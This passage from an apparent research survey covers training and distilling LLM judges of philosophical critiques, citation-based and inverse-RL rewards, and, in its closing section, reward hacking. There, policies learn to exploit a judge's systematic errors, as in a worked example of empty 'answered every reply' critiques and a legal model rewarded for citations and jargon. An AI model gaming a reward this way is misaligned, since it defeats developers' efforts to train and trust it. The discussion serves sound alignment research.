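The figure of 0.0532 is close to the 0.0501 that Opus 4.8 scored when it reasoned in the researchers' preliminary comparison, though the two tests may have used different critiques. The 0.0532 comes from a single split, without a margin of error. The improvement appeared in all five splits, so a lucky division of the data is unlikely to explain it, but the splits all draw on the same dataset and share any peculiarities it has.

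Earlier work gave reason to expect a smaller improvement. *JudgeLRM* (2025) compared five categories of questions and found that supervised fine-tuning improved judges less in categories where more of the judgements required reasoning. Judging a philosophical argument seems to require a lot of reasoning. One possible explanation is that the new judge improved mainly at recognising very bad critiques, which may take less reasoning than ranking two good ones.

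### Very bad critiques

Before fine-tuning, Qwen greatly overrated the critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or below. In one test set, its ratings averaged 0.72 for the 58 written by models and 0.62 for the 42 written by people. Fine-tuning reduced the share it rated 0.9 or higher from 29% to zero for the model-written critiques and from 10% to zero for the human-written ones.

The shape of the target could account for part of the fall to zero. There are no digits above 9, so even a bell curve centred on 9 has an average below 9. With σ = 1.5, for example, the average would be 8.1, which is 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge that matched such targets would hardly ever give any reasoning, good or bad, more than 0.9. The ranking error is better evidence of improvement, since it depends only on the order of the ratings and doesn't change if the judge compresses them all towards the middle.

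### Distrust of model prose

The researchers suggest that untrained Qwen may have taken fluency and confidence as signs of quality, and that training may have taught it to rely on them less. In an extreme version, the judge would have learned only to recognise model-written text and mark it down. Its ranking error on LMCA would fall, because the model-written critiques there are disproportionately weak, but it would be useless as a reward model. A policy's answers are all model-written, so the judge would mark them all down equally and give the policy no information about which was best.

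After training, the model also stopped giving very high ratings to bad critiques written by humans. Distrust of model-written prose cannot explain this change, but the evidence is limited because it involves only about four of the 42 critiques (10%).

The researchers also tested the judges on rewritten critiques. The trained judges kept their advantage over untrained Qwen, so they had not just memorised phrases from the training set. Ratings of the rewritten critiques were also very close to ratings of the originals, but this was already true before training, so it doesn't show what the judges learned from training.

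After three epochs, the trained judge did worse in Mandarin than untrained Qwen on two of the five splits. After twelve epochs on the fourth split, its error in Mandarin was almost as low as in English, although its training critiques were in English. So the improvement on that split can't have come only from recognising English turns of phrase.

The researchers acknowledge that signs of model authorship could still survive translation. For example, models may tend to list several loosely related worries, which would be just as recognisable in Mandarin. Some of these signs would also be legitimate grounds for a low rating, since LMCA's rubric gives little credit for worries that anyone who holds the position would already have considered. A more direct test would measure the ranking error only on pairs in which models wrote both critiques. A judge that had only learned to rate models' critiques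 lower would do no better on these pairs than it did before fine-tuning.

### One rater's standards

The judge may also have learned what one person likes. Emery Cooper rated nearly every critique in LMCA, so the judge is trained and tested mostly on her ratings. If she gives too little weight to objections that rest on intuition, for example, a judge that does the same will score better on the test.

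To lower its ranking error, a judge trained on Cooper's ratings has to learn which faults she considers serious. Learning only that she is strict would not help, because marking every critique down leaves the order unchanged. Many of the faults she considers serious will be real ones that any expert would object to. But LMCA's experts sometimes disagreed even after a long discussion, for example about whether a person without legs is unfree to walk, and on such questions the judge will tend to reproduce Cooper's view.

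Researchers could measure part of this with the independent ratings that three of Cooper's colleagues gave to many of the same critiques. If training on Cooper's ratings also brought the judge's ratings closer to theirs, the judge would have learned more than her personal preferences. It might still have learned standards that the four share but other philosophers would reject.

### Elicitation or new knowledge

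The judge is unlikely to have learned much philosophy from the ratings. A rating between 0 and 1 with two decimals has 101 possible values, so it carries at most 6.7 bits of information. The 262 ratings in the longer run carry at most about 1,750 bits, the equivalent of about 220 characters of plain text, or two or three sentences. The critiques contain far more information, but the judge is trained to predict only the ratings, not the text.

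The judge probably drew on knowledge it already had. Cooper and colleagues point out that the text on which models first train presumably contains both good and bad conceptual reasoning, so getting a model to apply the better standards may take some effort. The researchers who trained the judge interpret their results as elicitation, which means getting a model to use an ability it already has, and they consider current models "pretty under-elicited on conceptual reasoning".

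More passes through fewer critiques gave a better judge, which also fits this interpretation. If the judge had lacked facts, we would expect additional critiques to help it more than repetition. But the researchers didn't vary the number of critiques while keeping the amount of training fixed, so their results don't show how much the judge would gain from more data.

Ratings can still teach a judge specific verdicts. If Cooper gave middling ratings to several objections based on person-affecting views, the judge could learn to give the next such objection a middling rating without understanding what is wrong with it. This would help the judge rate objections to a new position about IVF or population policy, but not to one about voting systems. The researchers report no test on a topic absent from training. They could run one by leaving every position on decision theory, for example, out of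 the training data and testing the judge only on those.

If fine-tuning mainly elicits knowledge a model already has, it cannot make a judge identify a reply that its underlying model has never encountered and could not work out. The benefit may also be smaller for stronger models. Opus 4.8 rated critiques much better than Qwen without any such training, so it may already use more of its knowledge.

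The researchers see training a policy against their judge as the natural next step, and they expect reward hacking to be a major challenge.

### Citations as a judgement of research

Expert ratings are scarce, but researchers judge one another's work all the time by citing it. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used these citations to train a model called Scientific Judge. They formed 720,341 pairs from a set of 2.1 million papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. The model takes the two titles and abstracts, reasons about them, and predicts which paper has more citations.

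The judge was trained with reinforcement learning, receiving a reward of 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. This let it develop its own way of reasoning, so nobody had to write out reasoning for it to imitate. Researchers could train on LMCA in a similar way, rewarding a model for ratings close to the expert's.

The table shows the percentage of pairs that two of the models judged correctly before and after training on citations. A pair counts as correct only if the model chooses the right paper in both orders, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

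| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers published by 2024 | 58.1 → 77.3 | 69.7 → 82.7 |
| Citations of papers from 2025 | 64.7 → 80.9 | 71.7 → 83.1 |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 65.3 → 79.4 | 76.8 → 88.5 |
| Online attention | 70.5 → 82.6 | 78.1 → 86.3 |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on papers published by 2024 without this training, slightly less than the trained 30-billion-parameter model. Some of the small models' gains are less meaningful. A 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 5.3% to 61.9%, but its initial score, far below 25%, suggests that it had mostly been choosing by position, so much of its improvement may have come from learning to ignore the order.

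Tong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on computer science alone and tested it on other fields, a kind of test the LMCA judge has not had. Its accuracy rose by 8.8 percentage points in physics, 6.9 in mathematics and 10.1 in the remaining fields. Training on all fields had raised it by 22.4, 11.8 and 19.7 points, so roughly half the gain carried over to fields it had not trained on. With equal amounts of training data the share may be higher, because the judge trained on computer science had fewer pairs to learn from.

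The ability that carried over is predicting citations, which measure how much other researchers use or discuss a paper but don't directly measure whether its reasoning is sound. A researcher may cite a paper because it introduced a popular method, or in order to criticise it. Philosophers have discussed Anselm's ontological argument for the existence of God for more than nine hundred years, although most reject it. The judge also can't check a paper's reasoning, because it is given only the abstract. In one example, it preferred a paper on an optimisation algorithm partly on the grounds that such algorithms stay useful for longer than methods for producing training data.

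The judge's accuracy also rose, by 8 to 12 points for the two Qwen3 models, on pairs linked to the same university researcher and on pairs with closely matched topics, so it didn't learn only to recognise famous authors or fashionable topics. Its better predictions of reviewers' scores suggest that it learned something about quality too, since reviewers are supposed to read the whole paper. But reviewers also reward importance and novelty, which an abstract can convey without showing that the argument works.

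Citations could therefore help a model decide which questions are worth pursuing, but they are much less suitable for teaching it to notice that a critique puts the moral claim in the wrong premise of the Aunt Dahlia argument.

### A reward inferred from expert solutions

People also reveal their standards in the reasoning they write themselves. Inverse reinforcement learning takes examples of good behaviour and infers a reward that would explain them, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. *Learning a Dense Reasoning Reward Model from Expert Demonstration* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) applied the inverse method to school mathematics problems with human-written solutions.

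They trained two models together. A discriminator learns to tell the experts' solutions from the policy's, while the policy learns to write solutions that the discriminator takes for an expert's. If *D* is the probability the discriminator gives to an expert having written the text, the reward is

*r* = log *D* − log(1 − *D*)

The reward is about 1.39 when *D* is 0.8, 0 when *D* is 0.5, and −1.39 when *D* is 0.2. The method calculates the reward after every token, so the policy can learn where its solution departs from what an expert would write.

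An ideal discriminator outputs *D* = *p*_E / (*p*_E + *p*_π), where *p*_E and *p*_π are the probabilities that an expert and the current policy would write the text. The reward then simplifies to log(*p*_E / *p*_π), which measures how much more likely an expert is to write the text than the policy is, whether or not the difference reflects good reasoning. If experts tend to write "hence" where the policy writes "so", the policy can earn reward by switching to "hence".

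In the experiments, the reward tracked correctness to some extent, as the policy solved more problems when its average reward rose during training. However, it sometimes solved fewer problems on the first attempt than a model trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on expert solutions, and reinforcement learning with the known answers worked best. Fanconi and colleagues see the main advantage in the reward model itself, which can also pick out promising solutions after training.

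For conceptual questions, this method would need large amounts of reasoning written by experts, which the researchers who trained the LMCA judge wanted to avoid. Style would also be a bigger problem, because a discriminator that compared a model's critiques with the long ones by LMCA's makers could learn to tell them apart by the makers' distinctive style, regardless of the arguments.

The inferred reward also doesn't train the policy to become better than the experts. Once the policy's text is indistinguishable from theirs, *D* is always 0.5 and the reward is always 0. Human ratings could train a policy to surpass the rater, because she may recognise a better objection than she could have thought of herself and give it a high rating.

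### Using the ratings to test other training

Ratings that nobody trains on can still reveal whether other training has damaged a model's judgement. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used LMCA this way in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wanted models to prefer a modest, reliable gain to a gamble on a huge one, on the theory that people could then more easily pay a misaligned AI to cooperate. They wrote twelve descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained models to behave as if the description were always in their prompt.

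They then had the trained versions of two Gemma models rate 747 LMCA critiques. The table gives the custom weighted loss, so lower is better. They used their own prompt, so these losses are not comparable with those that Cooper and colleagues report.

| Version | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.355 | 0.318 |
| Twelve risk-averse characters | 0.341 to 0.357 | 0.310 to 0.324 |
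| Unrelated character | 0.378 | 0.347 |

Each figure has a 95% interval of about ±0.017. The scores of all the risk-averse versions fall within the untrained model's interval, so the training did no detectable harm to their judgement, though the test could miss a small effect.

The unrelated character, a small-town resident who looks after the local mineral collection, was a control. Its description doesn't mention risk or arguments. Both models became worse at rating critiques after training on it. The larger model's loss rose by 0.029, which is most of the difference between the two untrained models (0.037). The intervals before and after training overlap slightly, so this result is only suggestive. But it shows why a control is useful, since training can change a model's ratings for reasons unrelated to the intended content. The LMCA judge's experiment had no comparable control, such as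 a copy of Qwen trained on the same critiques with the ratings shuffled.

LMCA can serve as a test only for models that have not trained on its critiques. The first release announcement, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, offered to share about 500 of more than 1,000 rated critiques, so outside developers could not train on roughly half of them.

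## What can be distilled from a stronger reasoning model?

A model can learn a stronger model's way of reasoning, its judgements of reasoning, or both. In mathematics, small models have improved a lot by copying a stronger model's chains of thought, and as few as 20 examples can change how a model reasons. Models have also become better judges by copying the reasons a stronger model gave for its verdicts. For conceptual arguments, developers could use expert ratings to pick out the stronger model's better judgements, but we know of no published attempt.

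### Reasoning and judgements

A student that learns a teacher's reasoning becomes a policy, and one that learns its judgements becomes a judge.

| | Distilling reasoning | Distilling judgements |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Questions, with the teacher's chains of thought and answers | Finished answers, with the teacher's ratings of them and sometimes its reasons |
| What training optimises | How likely the student is to write what the teacher would write | How closely the student's ratings match the teacher's |
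| What comes out | A model that works on problems in the teacher's manner | A model that rates reasoning roughly as the teacher does |

With LMCA, for example, a student could learn to write critiques like the teacher's or to rate critiques as the teacher does. The two overlap when the teacher explains its ratings. The student then copies a judging trace, a chain of thought that ends in a rating.

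### Learning from the teacher's text or the student's own

In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the text and the student learns to imitate it. If *x* is the question, *y*ₜ is token number *t*, and *S* is the probability the student gives to that token after the ones before it, training minimises

loss = −Σₜ log *S*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁), where the teacher wrote *y*

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token. With *T* for the teacher's probabilities, training minimises

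loss = Σₜ [log *S*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁) − log *T*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)], where the student wrote *y*

The average of this loss over the student's texts is the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical.

Suppose a text about the Aunt Dahlia argument has reached the words "The moral content enters with the". The teacher gives "second" a probability of 90% and "first" 10%, while the student gives them 20% and 80%. Off-policy, the teacher usually writes "second". The student's loss on that word is then −log 0.2 ≈ 1.61, and training raises the probability it gives the word. On-policy, the student usually writes "first" and gets a reward of log(0.1/0.8) ≈ −2.08. When it writes "second", it gets log(0.9/0.2) ≈ 1.50.

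Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by an AI company, explains the main weakness of the off-policy method. The student practises continuing only texts that the teacher began. Once trained, it may make an early mistake that the teacher never makes. It then has to continue from a position it has not seen in training, and its errors can compound. On-policy training gives it practice at continuing its own texts.

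The two losses also have different effects on variety. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that the off-policy loss penalises a student for giving low probability to any output that is likely under the teacher, whereas the on-policy loss does not penalise it for missing good options that it never tries. If a teacher can produce four strong objections to a position and the student only ever writes one, on-policy distillation may improve that one and never teach the other three.

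Neither formula uses a known correct answer, so developers can apply both methods to conceptual questions, where they have nothing to check an answer against. But the teacher's probabilities measure only how likely the teacher is to write a given text itself.

### What the teacher's scores can show

Thinking Machines gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice melts, but a 4-billion-parameter student model treated the question as arithmetic. A much larger teacher model heavily penalised the tokens that began the wrong approach. It didn't penalise the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the preceding text. This is useful if the teacher penalises the false start, but if it doesn't, it may not penalise the errors that follow either.

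In mathematics, on-policy distillation is effective and needs relatively little computing. According to Qwen team figures quoted by Thinking Machines, a model scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME competition after off-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours, while using on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. Thinking Machines then tried the method on Qwen3-8B-Base, which had reached 60% after off-policy distillation on 400,000 problems. On-policy distillation on about 77,000 problems raised this to 70%. The company estimates that off-policy distillation would have needed about 2 million problems to reach the same score, assuming the earlier trend continued.

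*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) describes how the teacher's scores become less reliable as the student's text gets longer. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that developers must check the teacher's scores on text the student wrote. The scores could also be unreliable for a philosophical essay that starts from an odd premise, because the teacher would have to score an argument it would never have started.

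### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The best-known distilled reasoning models came from DeepSeek-R1. Its developers collected about 800,000 examples, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) divides into roughly 600,000 of reasoning and 200,000 of other tasks such as writing and role-play. They fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on these examples and did no reinforcement learning on them. The 7-billion-parameter distilled model scored 55.5% on the 2024 AIME, and the 14-billion-parameter one scored 69.7%.

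*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that DeepSeek reported better results from these students than from small models it trained directly with reinforcement learning. One plausible reason is that a small model rarely finds a good solution to a hard problem by itself, so it has few successes to reinforce, whereas a teacher can show it a solution. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' deduction experiments, small models learned to solve the price problems after the researchers placed a correct solution among the models' attempts.

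Later work found that much less data can change how a model reasons. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on 20 long solutions by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview turned Qwen2.5-32B into a reasoning model. Twenty solutions can't contain much mathematics, so Qwen2.5-32B must already have had most of the knowledge it needed, as the LMCA judge probably did.

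The same paper tried solutions by human annotators and by models without long reasoning, but even after several rounds of editing, these worked less well than the reasoning model's. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to teach a model conceptual reasoning from philosophers' examples. Experts' published arguments usually leave out the dead ends and the checking, which may be the most useful parts for training.

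### Style or ability?

An older worry is that imitation teaches a student model only its teacher's style. Thinking Machines cites *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) for the finding that a student can pick up its teacher's style and confidence without necessarily becoming as accurate.

The R1 students show that this is not always true. An AIME answer is a number, so a confident tone cannot make it correct. The students may still have copied a kind of style, but one that includes useful habits such as checking a result and trying another approach.

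The length of the copied reasoning also seems to matter. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) compared several ways of training models on mathematics. Only fine-tuning on long chains of reasoning consistently improved other kinds of reasoning, while short chains and further pretraining on mathematical text gave limited gains or none. The results don't show whether the gains extend to questions without known answers.

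The older worry still applies to those questions. A student model that learns to write "one might object that" and "on reflection" could sound like a careful philosopher and still miss a flawed premise. In mathematics a test would expose this, but in ethics we would need a judge that isn't fooled by style.

### When a better teacher does not help

A teacher model's test scores are a poor guide to how much a student model will learn from it. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained the same student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with two teachers that were about equally good at competition mathematics. The student improved more with the teacher whose likely next tokens overlapped more with its own at the start. In successful runs generally, the share of likely next tokens that student and teacher had in common rose from 72% to 91%, while in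 failing runs it hardly changed.

The teacher's training must also have added something that the student's has not. Distilling DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student of R1 into the 1.5-billion-parameter one improved the smaller model only a little, probably because both had been trained on the same data. Using a version of the 7-billion-parameter model that had gone through further reinforcement learning improved the smaller model much more.

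Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and trained it with its own earlier version as the teacher. The student lost almost exactly what it had gained. They then used a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, which scored slightly higher than the student, and the student fell to about the same level as with the first teacher. They conclude that on-policy distillation replaces the student's way of reasoning with the teacher's, whether or not the teacher's is better.

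The paper proposes two remedies for failing runs: fine-tuning the student on the teacher's text before distillation, and choosing problems from the teacher's training data. It also reports that even the teachers that failed tended to give higher total scores to correct solutions than to wrong ones. Such a teacher can apparently tell good solutions from bad even when its token-by-token guidance doesn't help the student produce good ones, so its judgements might be more useful than that guidance.

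### Judges that learn from a larger model's labels

Distilling judgements usually starts with a large model that labels steps or answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a small judge of mathematical steps on Gemini-3-Pro's labels, and it performed almost as well as Gemini. Other developers mix a larger model's labels with labels from sampled continuations. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared several such judges by having each one pick the best of eight answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The table shows the average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

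| Method of choosing an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer, no choice | 66.7% |
| The most common of eight answers | 68.7% |
| Two judges trained on continuations only | 68.7% and 69.0% |
| Two judges trained on continuations and a larger model's labels | 69.8% and 70.1% |
| A perfect choice among the eight | 75.7% |

The judges that also learned from a larger model did about one percentage point better. They had at least two and a half times as much training data, so the larger model may explain only part of the improvement. *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* reports that a judge trained on strong models' judgements is not guaranteed to keep improving as the dataset grows.

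The choice of teacher can change the standard of reasoning that a student model learns. *RAudit* (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 judge the same answers by five models to 1,000 questions about cause and effect. The study sorts models by how well they reason and how they react to criticism, and three of the five moved to a different category when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4o as the judge.

### A judge that reads a model's attention

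Developers can also train a judge on known answers and use a larger model only to check it. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a judge whose input is the internal state of the model that wrote the solution, rather than the solution's text. That state includes the model's attention, which is a record of how much each token drew on the tokens before it. The judge, which has only about 46 million parameters, compresses this record into 64 summary units, works out how they are connected, and gives the whole solution one score.

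For training, Han and colleagues took a right and a wrong solution to the same problem and used the loss

max(0, 0.2 − (*s*⁺ − *s*⁻))

where *s*⁺ is the score of the right solution and *s*⁻ the score of the wrong one. If the scores are 0.5 and 0.4, the loss is 0.1, and it reaches zero once the gap is at least 0.2. A second, much smaller loss teaches the judge to give a lower score when the researchers scramble the attention record. On solutions by Qwen3-4B-Base, the judge ranked 85.3% of pairs correctly, and 75.7% when the attention was shuffled.

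A larger model, GLM-5.1, then rated 1,200 solutions from each of two models on coherence, conciseness, lack of repetition, validity of steps and overall quality, each from 0 to 10. Among solutions with the right answer, the small judge's scores correlated with GLM-5.1's overall ratings at 0.40 for one model and 0.36 for the other. So the judge had learned something about quality beyond whether the answer was right, but its scores accounted for only about 13% to 16% of the variation in GLM-5.1's ratings. Those ratings are also a model's judgements, made with information about which solutions were right.

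Using the judge as an extra reward in reinforcement learning raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 33.4% to 34.8%. The share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 52.6% to 56.0%. The largest rise was on the AIME, where it solved two more of the 30 problems. The gains are small, and the method needs known answers to sort the solutions into right and wrong.

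### Think-J

In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) distilled judging traces and separately tested what the traces contributed. They started with 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers for which the better answer was known. They kept pairs that existing judges had got wrong at least once in three tries, removed near-duplicates, and filtered for accuracy, which left 707 pairs. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a judging trace for each pair, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller models on shortened versions.

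They then trained the judges further on HelpSteer2, a larger set of human preferences. In one version, a judge was rewarded when its verdict matched the human choice. In the other, another model wrote a trace for the verdict the judge had not given, so the judge could learn from one trace with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict for each pair of answers. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two answers. The last row shows the better result from the two versions.

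| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model reasons, then decides) | 77.5% | 58.8% |
| 707 traces from DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 76.5% |
| Also HelpSteer2, right verdicts without reasoning | 83.5% | 54.6% |
| Also HelpSteer2, traces with right verdicts only | 79.8% | 74.8% |
| Also HelpSteer2, full Think-J method | 85.3% | 84.1% |

The 707 traces helped Llama far more than Qwen. Part of Llama's gain only repaired a weakness, because the untrained model scored 68.8% when it gave its verdict immediately. Qwen's gain came entirely from difficult chat comparisons, where its score rose from 58.1% to 75.2%. It got slightly worse in the other three categories, including reasoning.

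Imitating more traces with the right verdict did not improve either model further. Huang and colleagues think a judge also has to learn from bad examples. The results support this, since the full method did better by 5.5 points for Qwen and 9.3 for Llama.

A judge can even learn to reason about answers without a teacher. In *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling*, Feng, He and colleagues (2025) had a model write a thought about each answer, then scored the answer by the probability that the model would output "Yes" when asked whether it was good. Training on human choices reinforced thoughts that led to a high score for the preferred answer and discouraged thoughts that led to a high score for the other. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, their judge chose the preferred answer in 70.4% of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, 61.4% for following instructions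 and 85.4% for mathematics. RM-R1, an earlier judge trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, scored 62.7%, 52.2% and 55.0%. But Feng and colleagues trained on 14,000 to 20,000 comparisons for each task, while LMCA has fewer than 1,500 rated critiques.

### Filtering a teacher's traces by expert ratings

Developers might get more training data from a small set of expert ratings by using it to select a teacher's judging traces. The teacher would rate each critique many times, explaining its rating each time, and the developers would fine-tune a student on the traces whose ratings are close to the expert's. With 16 attempts at each of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version of LMCA, the teacher would write about 15,000 traces before selection, with no further work from the experts.

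Take the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, which locates the moral claim in the first premise. One expert gave it an overall rating of 0.05. Suppose the developers keep every trace within 0.10 of that, so any rating up to 0.15 passes. The 16 attempts might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Ratings | Main reason in the trace | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 | The first premise only reports a belief, so somebody who denies all moral duties can accept it | Yes |
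| 0.08 | The argument is invalid, and the critique wrongly calls it valid | Yes |
| 0.15 | The critique is too short to refute anything | Yes |
| 0.30 | The first premise only reports a belief, but the critique is clear and deserves some credit | No |
| Ten ratings from 0.45 to 0.95 | The critique rightly finds an "ought" in the first premise | No |

The filter removes the ten traces that repeat Claude Opus 4's mistake, a large improvement, but two of the five it keeps have bad reasons. The argument is valid, and a short critique can refute it. The filter also discards a trace that found the real problem and was merely too generous.

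Some bad traces will pass by luck. If a teacher picked ratings at random between 0 and 1, each attempt would have a 15% chance of landing in this range, and at least one of the 16 would land in it about 93% of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁶ ≈ 0.93). A narrower range would admit fewer bad traces, but the experts' ratings are too noisy for a very narrow one.

The filter keeps traces based on a bad rule only when the resulting rating is close to the expert's. If a teacher marked down every short critique, its ratings of the good ones would be far from the expert's, and the filter would drop those traces. But low ratings are common in LMCA, so bad reasons for a low rating would pass the filter more often than bad reasons for a high one.

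Developers could also compare the other six ratings. The experts rated this critique between 0 and 0.20 for correctness. A trace with complaints only about length would probably include a higher correctness rating, and the filter could then reject it. The trace that calls the argument invalid would still pass, because its verdict is also that the critique is incorrect and weak.

Someone has to read the reasons to catch that trace. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges of AI agents, has a separate category for when a judge flags the right place with poor reasoning. An LMCA expert could sort a sample of the kept traces in the same way, which should take less time than writing good traces.

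We know of no report of this method being used on conceptual arguments. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* used expert ratings but no traces. The closest test is the row in the Think-J table for traces with right verdicts only. It gives reason for caution, because training on those traces added nothing beyond training on the first 707. The eleven rejected traces in the example may therefore be worth keeping as examples of what to avoid. Developers could also borrow from Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), who first train a judge to write traces, then train it again on traces it wrote itself, with a loss that depends on how far a numerical score is from the right one.

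### The teacher's blind spots

The filter works only if the teacher sometimes gets a critique right. If it misreads the Aunt Dahlia argument in 98% of its attempts, there is a 72% chance that all 16 attempts will be wrong (0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.72). The method therefore yields the fewest good traces on the critiques the teacher most often gets wrong, which are the ones where the experts have the most to teach.

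One way around this is to show the teacher the expert's rating and ask for an explanation. Think-J's additional model writes traces for a given verdict, and *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes a version of on-policy distillation that gives the teacher the reference solution. But a rating of 0.05 doesn't include reasons, as a reference solution in mathematics does, so a teacher that cannot identify what is wrong with a critique can still produce a fluent explanation, just as Think-J's model writes explanations for wrong verdicts.

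Without any filter, the student learns to match the teacher's predictions, including the wrong ones. If the teacher in the earlier example gave 90% to "first" instead of "second", on-policy distillation would reward the student for repeating the teacher's mistake. Thinking Machines calls the reward from on-policy distillation "unhackable" because a student can do well only by writing text that the teacher assigns high probability, but this doesn't stop the student from learning the teacher's errors.

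Distillation therefore still depends on a capable judge. Qwen 3.6-27B could probably learn a good deal about rating critiques from Opus 4.8, but somebody first has to establish that Opus 4.8 rates them well. The developers of the strongest model also have no stronger one to distil from.

### Can a student beat its teacher?

A teacher model can provide better training material than its typical output. In Ding and colleagues' comparison, a single answer was right 66.7% of the time, the most common of eight answers 68.7%, and the answer the best judge chose 70.1%. A student that learned to give the chosen answers on its first attempt would be more accurate than the model that wrote them. Van Niekerk and colleagues' model did this on a small scale, improving at school mathematics after it learned to prefer its own most confident answers.

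Ding and colleagues also show how much filtering can improve labels from a weak model. A model with 1.5 billion parameters supplied the continuations for their step labels. They favoured problems the small model usually solved, where its labels contained fewer errors, and they adjusted the scores of steps near the first apparent mistake for its ability:

adjusted score = min(*c* / *a*, 1)

Here *c* is the share of continuations from a step that reach the known answer, and *a* is the share of the model's complete attempts at the problem that reach it. If the model solves a problem half the time and succeeds from a certain step 40% of the time, the step scores 0.8 instead of 0.4. With these changes, a judge's score on ProcessBench rose from 19.9 to 59.1. The resulting judge was roughly as good as one trained on human labels. The small model only tried to finish the solutions, and its answers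 were checked against an answer key, so this isn't quite a case of a student outscoring its teacher.

Averaging and filtering correct different errors. If a teacher's ratings of a critique scatter around 0.6 when the expert's rating is 0.05, the average of 16 attempts will still be close to 0.6. Filtering can still select the rare attempt near 0.05, because it uses information from outside the teacher. In Ding and colleagues' work, this information came from known answers. For conceptual arguments, it would have to come from experts.

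Different teachers may also have different weaknesses. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method that sends each question to a teacher for its field. A student could therefore learn ethics from one model and decision theory from another, and might be better overall than either.

If none of the teachers ever explains why a critique fails, an expert has to. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a way to do this without having experts write thousands of traces. Senior experts explain in interviews how they evaluate the same model answers, and the researchers turn their reasoning into written standards, then labelling instructions, and finally an automated judge. The paper finds that cases on which the experts disagree are especially informative, and LMCA's experts have already spent hours discussing their own disagreements.

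## What happens when a model is trained against a judge of reasoning?

When developers train a policy against a fixed judge, the policy tends to improve at first and then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the experiments so far, this has happened even when the judge scored well on a test set. In mathematics, the exploitation began considerably later when the judge had help from an opponent, a model that looks for flaws in the policy's answers. We know of no published experiment that has tried this with a judge built from expert ratings of conceptual arguments.

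### How a judge can pass a test and fail as a reward

A test set measures how often a judge is right about existing texts. Training a model against the judge changes which texts the judge rates, because the model comes to produce more of the texts that the judge overrates.

Suppose a judge approves or rejects critiques and is right about 950 of 1,000 ordinary ones. Of its 50 mistakes, 40 follow no pattern. In the other 10, it approves worthless critiques that claim to have answered every possible reply, because it approves any critique that makes this claim. The model being trained starts by making the empty claim in 1% of its critiques. The judge approves all of these and 30% of the others. For simplicity, suppose each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of critique by its approval rate, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100%.

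| Rounds of training | Critiques with the empty claim | Critiques the judge approves | Critiques the judge is right about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 31% | 95% |
| 2 | 10% | 37% | 86% |
| 4 | 55% | 69% | 43% |
| 6 | 93% | 95% | 6% |

The judge does not change, but after six rounds it is wrong about nearly everything the policy writes. Correcting its one systematic mistake beforehand would have raised its test score only from 95% to 96%, and a smaller test set of 100 critiques would have a 37% chance of containing no examples of the mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A judge that was right only 90% of the time could be a safer reward if its mistakes followed no pattern that the policy could learn.

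### Rewarding the look of expertise

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tested an extreme case, a reward that takes no account of whether the reasoning is any good. They trained Qwen3-8B on legal yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of evidence is hearsay, with the reward

*r* = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

Each quantity is the number of standard deviations by which a response differs from the untrained model's average, capped at 3. Correct answers earned no reward. The table shows results on 320 questions not used in training.

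| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
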